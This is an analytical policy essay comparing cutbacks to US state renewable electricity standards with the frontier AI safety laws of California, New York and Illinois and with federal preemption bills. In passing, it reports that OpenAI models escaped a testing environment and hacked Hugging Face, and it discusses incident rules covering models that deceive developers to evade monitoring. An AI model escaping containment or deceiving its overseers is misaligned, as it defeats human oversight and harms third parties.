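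In 2022 Rhode Island committed to 100 percent renewable electricity by 2033. Governor Dan McKee, a Democrat, proposed in January 2026 to move the deadline to 2050 and let existing plants, including nuclear and hydroelectric plants, supply up to 25 percent of the requirement. The state's budget office estimated that his package would save customers $64 million in 2027 and $572 million over five years, according to Providence Business News. His spokesperson said families needed relief immediately and partly blamed President Trump, who had tried to stop offshore wind farms.

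The legislature, also controlled by Democrats, refused to move the deadline, but its budget lets existing nuclear and hydroelectric plants meet up to 14 percent of the state's electricity needs in 2027, rising to 20 percent in 2033 (McCarthy and Shemkus, *Clean energy and efficiency spared in Rhode Island budget process*, 2026). The House passed the budget 65 to 10 and the Senate 32 to 6 (Rhode Island General Assembly, *General Assembly approves 2027 state budget bill*, 2026). McKee held a signing ceremony on June 12 (News From The States, *McKee signs $15.2B FY27 budget to great fanfare from lawmakers and advocates*, 2026).

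Rhode Island weakened its standard, although the General Assembly's summary said that the 2033 goal "remains intact". The target is still 100 percent by 2033, but it no longer has to be met entirely with renewable power. Under the old rule, a supplier with 10 million MWh of sales in 2033 would have needed renewable certificates for all of those sales. It can now cover 2 million MWh with power from existing plants that may be selling to someone else today.

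It is also unclear how much the fight over the deadline was about customers' bills. The Rhode Island Governor's Office credits the final budget with $500 million in energy relief over five years, not far below the estimate for McKee's plan. The two figures may cover different measures, but if they are roughly comparable, the legislature found most of the savings while keeping the 2033 deadline.

Rhode Island offers some of the best evidence that a standard can create groups that will defend it. Labor unions, renewable developers and environmental groups all opposed Governor McKee's plan, according to E&E News' *Rhode Island legislators rebuff Democratic governor on climate cuts*. They beat a Democratic governor, whose party usually supports these laws, while the state's utility bills were among the highest in the country. Party control can't explain that result, since Democrats were on both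 sides. But McKee was facing a competitive primary, so some legislators may have felt safer opposing him.

### Michigan and California

In 2026 the Michigan House passed two bills, by 58 to 47 and 57 to 48, to repeal the clean electricity law that Democrats had passed in 2023. Pauline Wendzel, a Republican sponsor, wanted the state to favor the cheapest sources of energy. Democrats answered that war with Iran had raised the price of fossil fuels, which made wind, solar and nuclear power a safer choice. The bills were unlikely to pass the Senate, where Democrats still had a majority, according to WKAR's *Michigan House votes to undo Michigan clean energy standards*.

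Michigan's target has therefore depended on a general feature of American legislatures. Democrats needed both chambers and the governor to pass the law, but they need only one of the three to protect it. This lets a target outlast the majority that created it, even before it has produced an industry to lobby for it. The election in November 2026 could end this protection.

California hasn't changed its targets for 2030 or 2045. Barbose lists it only among the states that made minor revisions, such as changes to eligibility and the banking of certificates. Perhaps nobody had much reason to attack the targets. Barbose expects California to need very little new supply until the mid-2030s, because its suppliers have a surplus and a stock of banked certificates.

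Attack of the Fanboy, a site known mainly for covering video games, reports that the state did loosen its carbon market and that companies will get more than $3 billion in free pollution allowances. New York's governor had also shelved a carbon market in 2025. Both cases fit the idea that a carbon price is easier to attack than a renewable requirement because customers can see the price, but two states are limited evidence.

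### How the cuts compare with the earlier reversals

| State | Change since 2025 | Later target | Who was in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Repealed its standard | None | Republican regulators |
| North Carolina | Dropped the 2030 emissions target for Duke | 2050 kept | Republican legislature, Democratic governor |
| Connecticut | Lowered the main requirement through 2030 | No later cut listed | Democrats |
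| New Jersey | Froze the requirement for a year | Kept | Democrats |
| New York | Stopped requiring rules to meet its 2030 emissions limit | 2050 limit and electricity targets kept | Democrats |
| Rhode Island | Let existing nuclear and hydropower count | 2033 kept | Democrats |

Republicans held the legislature in every state that weakened its standard between 2014 and 2021, but four of the six states in the table were under Democratic control. This weakens the suggestion that lasting Democratic majorities keep targets from falling. Party control still seems to predict whether a state repeals its standard better than whether it loosens it. Arizona's Republican regulators abolished their standard and Michigan's House Republicans tried to abolish theirs, while the four Democratic states slowed, narrowed or postponed parts of the policy but kept it.

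National conservative groups led the campaign for repeal in 2012 and 2013, but the governors of New York and Rhode Island made the 2026 proposals themselves. Both governors had to answer to voters for high energy bills, whatever they thought of renewable energy in principle.

Opponents have complained about cost in both periods. The complaint is more plausible in states where compliance now makes up more than 10 percent of bills than it was in Kansas, where regulators had put the cost below 2 percent. But repealing an average standard would lower a $150 bill by only about $7.50, and delaying or trimming it would save less. States with monopoly utilities generally have the lowest compliance costs, yet Arizona and North Carolina, which both have such utilities, abandoned more of their targets than New Jersey did.

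The standards may be vulnerable mainly because legislators can vote to remove a charge from next year's bills, while they can't do much about the world price of gas. McCarthy and Shemkus make this point about programs that pay for insulation and efficient appliances. Maryland scaled back its efficiency goals in May 2026 in a law that supporters expect to save households about $150 a year. The Massachusetts House voted to cut $1 billion from a $4.5 billion three-year efficiency budget. Defenders say these programs save customers money in the long run, but that is little help to a politician who needs lower bills before an election.

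New Jersey's freeze helped lower certificate prices across the Mid-Atlantic, so its neighbors had less reason to cut their own targets. That makes a simple race to the bottom less likely.

However, states did use one another as examples. Michael Stenhouse, who runs a free-market group in Rhode Island, argued for change by pointing out that many other northeastern states had modified their policies or signaled they would. This is weak evidence that the states influenced one another, because they all faced rising bills and the same hostile federal government.

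States cut near-term obligations more than long-term ones. North Carolina dropped its 2030 target and kept its 2050 target, New York did the same with its economy-wide limits, and New Jersey froze its requirement for a single year. Ohio's legislature likewise started with a two-year freeze in 2014 and did not cut the final target until 2019. Rhode Island is a partial exception, because its legislature protected a deadline only seven years away.

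The survival of a distant target is only weak evidence that the ratchet works, because a target isn't really tested until suppliers have to start paying for it. A 2050 target costs nobody anything in 2026, so keeping it takes little political strength, and it lets a governor who cancels an earlier deadline claim to be committed to the same goal.

Barbose calculates that existing state renewable standards require about 70 million MWh of new supply a year until 2030, compared with growth of about 20 million MWh a year over the past five years. Most of the near-term need is in the Mid-Atlantic and the Northeast, where Democratic states have been loosening their rules. New York has a 2030 target of 70 percent renewable electricity, which its regulators can suspend without the legislature's approval.

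## 2024 to 2026: frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

While several states were loosening their electricity targets, California, New York and Illinois passed the first state laws on frontier AI. California's governor signed its law in September 2025, New York's in December, and Illinois's in July 2026. Each later law is stricter than the one before it in at least one respect, which looks like the start of a ratchet. But the California and New York bills lost some of their strictest provisions before they took their final form.

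The laws apply to frontier developers, companies that train a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They deal with catastrophic risk, which all three define in nearly the same words as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control. The laws do not cover biased hiring software, regardless of how much harm it does.

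### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 53 the next year, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. A memo from the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

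SB 53 mainly requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists ten topics the plan must cover, such as how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the law doesn't set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. A company can make its plan less cautious, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

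By the measure used for electricity standards, this is not very stringent. The legislature's findings acknowledge that the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily. But under SB 53, the attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for each violation when a company breaks its promises. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion.

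An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own plans, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. The auditor's results would have gone to the attorney general. Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing SB 53.

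The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to a bill analysis (California Legislature's *SB 53*). Anthropic was the only major developer to endorse it, according to Terms.Law (2026), a legal analysis site. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, a news article reposted by meetrajeshwar (2025), describes the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with OpenAI and Meta. The Senate approved the final text 29 to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*).

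### New York's bill loses most of its text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's bill became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 and, the following March, signed an amendment she had negotiated with legislators. The dates come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

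The amendment repealed the original text and replaced much of it with California's. It lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The June version would have let the attorney general seek up to $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendment also delayed the effective date to January 1, 2027. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the original would have taken effect 90 days after signing, which would have been in March 2026.

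Developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours, but fewer incidents count than in the June version. That version required them to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if the event provided clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires them to report a theft or loss of control only if the event causes death or bodily injury or qualifies under another heading. One such heading covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

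California and Illinois use the same definition, and it could exclude some events that most people would call serious. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Forkast's coverage of OpenAI's lobbying. Nobody was reported hurt, so a developer might not have to report a similar incident unless lawyers could fit it under the heading for deceptive models. A narrow definition can weaken a reporting rule even if its numbers stay the same, just as accepting more energy sources can weaken a renewable standard without changing its target.

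At least one change broadened the bill's coverage. The original covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and the amendment dropped that condition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment also moved the heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a well-funded startup with expensive models but little revenue may have fewer duties than before.

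New York's final act is stricter than California's in several ways. The deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours instead of 15 days, and it runs from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. Large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts with a new state office and pay the office's costs. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation. But the act doesn't protect whistleblowers, and New York, like California, dropped an audit requirement that safety advocates wanted.

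### Illinois requires audits

Illinois's SB 315 was modeled on the California and New York laws, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* reports that the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 22, 2026. The House followed five days later. The bill faced much less opposition than most of the renewable laws since 2002.

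The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds the annual audit that California and New York had dropped. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire a third party to check whether it has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, public reports and honest statements. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that they be read on its premises and not copied. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

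The audit covers compliance, which is narrower than safety. If a developer's framework promises to test every model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests and whether its internal controls worked. A developer that had promised only an easy test could pass the audit with a dangerous model. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The act forbids either company from having a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the result, but an auditor might still be lenient with a client it wants to keep.

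Opponents, including the Center for American Entrepreneurship in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026), argue that no infrastructure exists to audit these companies credibly. The 2028 start partly addresses this by giving auditors about a year and a half from the bill's passage to develop the expertise. It also means that the most demanding part of the law places little burden on developers at first.

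Illinois also delayed the duty to publish a framework until 2028. The delay matters less for developers operating in all three states, because California's law already requires them to publish a framework and New York's will from 2027.

### The three laws compared

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
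| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
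| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

Law firms disagree on some of these details. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, gives New York a threshold of 100 people harmed and $100 million in computing costs. The amended act has neither, so these figures probably come from the original. If so, the amendment slightly tightened the definition of catastrophe but weakened most other provisions.

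Illinois and California's SB 53 both require large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* cites these requirements as the reason Illinois's whistleblower rules are stronger than California's, even though California already had them. California's rules are arguably stronger, since they let an employee who wins in court recover attorney's fees. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must also prove it would have acted the same way anyway.

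The penalties in the table apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic information about new models, but the three laws set no comparable fine if they fail to.

Registration is also a modest duty. A large developer must name its main owners, its offices and three contacts, and it faces a penalty of $1,000 a day if it doesn't file. Neither New York nor Illinois makes registration a license that officials can refuse because a model is unsafe.

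A company that operates in all three states has to meet the strictest entry in each row. From 2028, such a company will have to report incidents within 72 hours, protect whistleblowers, register every year and pay for an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer their models across the country. By contrast, a utility in Oregon does not have to meet California's renewable electricity target, so each legislature has to act for itself.

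### OpenAI changes its position

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws, which it said risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). It then lobbied against California's SB 53 but eventually endorsed it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy*. In New York it pressed Governor Hochul to align the state's law with California's.

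By May 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had called this approach "reverse federalism" in an interview (Bordelon 2026, *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*). With Congress deadlocked, he wanted several large states to pass laws that "mirror each other" until they amounted to a national standard. A company that would prefer one federal law has reason to want this, since the alternative could be dozens of different state laws.

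OpenAI also supported Illinois's bill, including the audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* attributes part of the bill's success to a "sudden change of heart" by a key participant in the debate, presumably OpenAI. Anthropic supported the bill too.

But they seem to want different things from the states. Terms.Law describes Anthropic's strategy as a ratchet, in which each state exceeds the last and raises standards across the industry. After California, Anthropic backed stronger bills in New York and Illinois, then supported language in a Massachusetts bond bill that would require leading companies to engage independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. That would go beyond the Illinois audit, because the evaluators would examine the danger itself as well as the company's paperwork.

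Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, asks states to keep to three common elements: safety frameworks with public risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He warns that "policy creep" beyond these would create a patchwork of laws and divert money from safety. He also wants federal experts to handle the most technical reviews. His proposal would limit how far states could go, but his July list included audits, which neither California nor New York requires. Other states that followed OpenAI's advice would have to tighten their laws to match Illinois.

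Forkast suggests that the Hugging Face attack accelerated OpenAI's move toward regulation. It may have, since the company later endorsed several California bills, including one on biological threats. But the attack can't have started the move, because Lehane announced the strategy in May and OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois bill before the attack.

### California's 2026 laws are voluntary for developers

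In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws on audits. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets up a system for assessing AI models and the organizations that evaluate them, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity.

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 seems to require developers to hire an auditor. SB 813's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's statement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 may impose real conditions on auditors who register, but developers would still be free to avoid those auditors. The statement also calls SB 813 the first AI safety law of its kind in the country, which is true only if one doesn't count Illinois's audit mandate, which was signed more than two months earlier.

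The version of SB 813 that an Assembly committee considered in July would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and a more demanding one for companies that wanted to exceed it. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself have made a company liable. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court could have considered an audit, but passing one would not have decided the case. The final law puts a different agency in charge.

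California legislators had proposed mandatory audits several times. The committee's analysis lists earlier versions of SB 53 and of two bills on companion chatbots that would have required them. The legislature removed the requirement from one of the chatbot bills, and Newsom vetoed the other. The committee suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of rules on who may audit AI systems and by what standards. As evidence, it cited a letter in which the state Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and two other business groups complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent".

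That explanation is only partly convincing. SB 813 was supposed to supply the missing standards, but TechNet opposed it anyway because it would add to the differences between states. The Chamber opposed it unless it was amended, arguing that a seven-member commission could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. Some objections to audits may therefore remain even after California has qualified auditors and clear standards. Still, a registry would make it easier for the legislature to require audits later.

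### Colorado and Utah move the other way

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI law, which was much broader than these, with a lighter one. Utah legislators also withdrew an AI bill. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* attributes the retreats in Colorado, Utah and Texas to a December 2025 federal executive order that threatened to withhold money from states with conflicting laws. The timing fits, but legislators in these states may also have had their own reasons, and the order did not stop New York or Illinois.

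The law firm Akerman contrasts Colorado's original act, which it says tried to regulate what developers' models say or do, with the Illinois law, which mostly makes companies publish their plans and lets others judge them. The frontier laws may have passed because requiring disclosure gives companies less to fight. If so, their passage is weak evidence of how stricter rules would fare.

Colorado is also the clearest case so far of a state weakening an AI law it had already passed. Counting only the three frontier laws would leave it out, much as studying only California and Germany would leave out the renewable standards that states froze or repealed.

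### Why this is convergence more than a ratchet

California, New York and Illinois almost certainly influenced one another's AI laws. The laws contain long passages of identical text, including the threshold of 50 people, which the three legislatures are very unlikely to have written independently. Influence was harder to establish for renewable standards, where researchers struggled to tell whether neighboring states had copied each other or just had similar wind and politics.

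But copying doesn't show that the states were competing, and the dates are evidence against the idea that each was trying to beat the last. New York's legislature had chosen its 72-hour deadline before California enacted its 15-day one. When Hochul and the legislators rewrote the act, they moved it closer to California's law and kept a few of the original's stricter provisions. The final law goes further than California's mainly because the original bill did.

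Illinois is a better candidate for a competitive ratchet, since its legislators knew what the other two states required and went beyond it. But advocates had already asked for audits in California and New York, and they may simply have found, with the help of OpenAI's support, a legislature that would agree. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker complained at the signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act, and he presented the law as a way to protect the public. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom had called California's law a blueprint for other states. Both remarks sound more like attempts to set a common standard than boasts about having the toughest law.

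A competitive ratchet would also require an earlier state to tighten its own frontier law after another state overtook it, and none of the laws described here is an example of that. New York's amendment weakened its law overall, and California responded to the spread of mandatory audits with a voluntary system based partly on a 2025 bill. California may also be under little pressure to match Illinois, because the same companies will have to publish their Illinois audits, which Californians can read without passing a law.

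The evidence therefore best fits convergence on California's template, with one substantial increase in Illinois. It is too early to rule out a ratchet, because all three AI laws passed within about ten months, whereas California waited four years before it first tightened its renewable standard.

All three laws require regular reports that could lead to changes. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. A new computing threshold could bring more companies under the law or exempt some. New York's office must report every year from 2028, and Illinois's agency every year from 2029, and both can recommend changes to the law. California's legislature also found that smaller companies' models may eventually become dangerous enough to need further legislation.

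Illinois's audits, the strictest duty in these laws, start in January 2028. States have often delayed renewable requirements shortly before suppliers had to meet them, so the months before that date will be an early test of whether the audit requirement takes effect as written.

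## Federal preemption of renewable standards and of AI laws

Congress could cancel Illinois's audits before they begin in 2028, because a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state laws. Floor preemption overrides only state rules that are weaker than the federal one. Ceiling preemption also overrides stricter rules, so it would stop a ratchet in every state at once. Congress has never set a ceiling on renewable portfolio standards (RPS), but it might set one on AI laws.

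### Why states could keep raising electricity targets

The Federal Power Act of 1935 gives federal regulators authority over wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission. It leaves retail sales and the choice of power plants largely to the states. An RPS regulates what retail sellers buy, so it falls mostly under state authority. In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland program that guaranteed a new gas plant a different price from the one set in a federally supervised auction. But the justices said they were not questioning state measures to support clean power that don't depend on a plant's sales in the wholesale market.

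Congress came closest to a national renewable standard in June 2009, when the House passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act by 219 to 212. The bill would mainly have created a national carbon market, but it would also have required large electricity suppliers to meet 20 percent of their sales by 2020 with renewable power and, up to a limit, energy savings. The Senate never voted on it, and Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010 because they lacked the 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

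That bill would have set a minimum for renewable electricity and let states require more, so California could still have adopted its 33 percent target in 2011. If Congress had made 20 percent a maximum instead, a California seller of 10 million MWh would have needed at most 2 million certificates, not 3.3 million. The bill would have restricted state carbon markets more, by suspending them from 2012 to 2017. So even a House majority that wanted a strict national climate policy was willing to stop states from running their own carbon markets for those years.

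Opponents also challenged the standards in court under the Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that burden interstate trade. In *Energy and Environment Legal Institute v. Epel* (2015), a group whose members included a coal company argued that Colorado's standard in effect regulated out-of-state power plants, since the state shares a grid with ten others. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, rejected the argument. He wrote that the rule the group relied on applied to laws that control prices and tie them to prices in other states. Colorado's law did neither, and it treated generators the same wherever they were. If any effect on out-of-state companies were enough to void a law, many ordinary health and safety rules would be void too.

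Connecticut's standard was a harder case because it did depend on location. The state counted certificates only from New England or from neighboring areas that delivered power into the region, so it wouldn't accept those from a Georgia plant that belonged to Allco, a solar developer. In *Allco Finance v. Klee* (2017), another appeals court upheld the restriction because Connecticut had a legitimate interest in getting more renewable power onto the grid that served its residents.

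The legally risky part of these laws was their preference for local plants, and a legislature could drop that preference without lowering its target. In 2013 Judge Richard Posner remarked, in a case about paying for transmission lines, that Michigan could not discriminate against renewable power from other states. Massachusetts dropped an in-state restriction after a power company sued.

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14260, directing the attorney general to identify state climate and energy laws she considered illegal and try to stop them. By early May, the Justice Department had sued New York and Vermont over laws that charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage, and Hawaii and Michigan to keep them from suing oil companies. None of the four suits challenged a renewable standard. The states' own legislators and regulators made the cuts to electricity targets since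 2025.

### Attempts to override AI laws without a federal replacement

The Federal Power Act reserves the regulation of electricity generation largely to the states. No statute does the same for AI models, so states have been free to regulate them mainly because Congress has not acted.

In 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, later called the moratorium a "messaging amendment" and said he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House (MeriTalk's *Obernolte*). Its supporters tried again with the annual defense bill in December 2025 and failed. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was open to overriding state laws but objected that Congress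 couldn't replace them "with nothing," according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). The Senate vote is therefore weak evidence about how senators would treat a bill that paired preemption with federal safety rules.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration deemed "onerous" would also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies had to consider withholding grants (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

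An executive order can't void a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. The Commerce Clause argument against the frontier AI laws looks weak because those laws treat developers the same wherever they are based. In 2023 the Supreme Court, in another opinion by Gorsuch, upheld a California law on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

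On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement that offers a different theory. Under that theory, a law like Colorado's original AI act is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement is only the agency's view, and a court would be free to reject it.

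Pressure seems to have affected state AI laws more than litigation has. Colorado replaced its act before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a frontier AI bill, HB 286, which passed a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." The bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

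### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that included federal safety rules. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the act could override all three state frontier laws. The block would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. The federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

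In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its preemption.

The sponsors then split up the 269-page draft because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight House committees (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The catastrophic-risk rules became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on July 23.

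The July FRONTIER Act would override less state law than the June draft, but for longer. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports. States could still pass general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. The June draft targeted a California law that makes developers summarize their training data, but that law would probably survive the FRONTIER Act because its disclosures are not about catastrophic risk.

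The June draft limits preemption to three years, while Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, although people still discuss the two proposals as if they were one. Fiefia criticized the bill's three-year preemption at a panel in December, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection would apply more strongly to the FRONTIER Act's indefinite preemption.

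The bill doesn't define "new." If the word means obligations that states adopt after the federal law, California, New York and Illinois would keep their current rules but couldn't tighten them. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, parts of their existing laws would be preempted too. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at all three states' laws, so the sponsors evidently intended to reach existing laws. On that reading, Section 9 could also leave a gap between state and federal requirements, because it has no delayed start and developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal safety framework.

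### A high ceiling that states could not raise

The FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws in most respects. Developers would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The largest developers would need a licensed organization to assess, at least every six months, whether they were keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low. The bill defines risks as "acceptable" when a model's expected benefits outweigh them, which leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, and the secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

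A safety advocate might reasonably accept a ceiling in exchange for all that, if they could trust Congress and the Commerce Department to keep the rules up to date. The bill lets the department strengthen the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but the department could only raise, not lower, the thresholds that determine which companies the bill covers. If better methods let a developer train a dangerous model with half the threshold of 10^26 operations, the developer would have no federal duties. States couldn't fill the gap in the three areas either, because Section 9 protects anyone who builds an AI model, including companies below the federal threshold.

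State attorneys general could still enforce the federal rules in court, but states would lose the power to strengthen much of the law.

### What a floor would change for Illinois

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. In July, she had praised the original bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

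A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $4 billion on AI over three years would be large enough for the FRONTIER Act's annual audit, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, but too small for the six-monthly assessments of the danger itself. Suppose Illinois passes a successor to SB 315 that requires those assessments of every developer with more than $500 million in revenue.

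| Illinois rule | July bill (ceiling) | November revision (floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual compliance audit, as in SB 315 | Void if "new" covers existing laws | Little practical effect if the federal audit is at least as strict |
| Successor: danger assessed every six months | Void | Stands |
| Successor: stronger whistleblower protection | Probably stands, since it is outside the three areas | Stands |

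Over three years, the developer would have three compliance audits under the ceiling. Under the floor, it would also have six assessments of whether its models were dangerous, and other states could copy Illinois or go further.

Trahan's summary leaves open who would decide whether a state law is "more protective," a question Broadband Breakfast raises. Judges will decide unless the final text assigns the decision to an agency. A developer could sue Illinois before its law took effect, or wait and argue preemption when the attorney general sought a penalty.

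Congress could instead have an agency decide whether states may exceed federal standards, as it did for car pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, California determines whether its standards, taken as a whole, are at least as protective as the federal ones, and then needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency. This system let California set stricter standards than the federal government for decades, but in 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked several waivers. For AI, the Commerce Department would presumably apply a similar test, and a state's ability to tighten its law could depend on who was president.

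Some state and federal rules would be hard for either a judge or an agency to compare. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours, but only when someone is hurt, while the federal law allows 72 hours and covers many more incidents. The 24-hour deadline would probably survive if the test compares individual provisions, but if it compares whole laws, the deadline could be preempted along with the state's narrower definition of an incident.

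### The case for and against a single standard

The tech industry mainly argues that companies need one set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the group's assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

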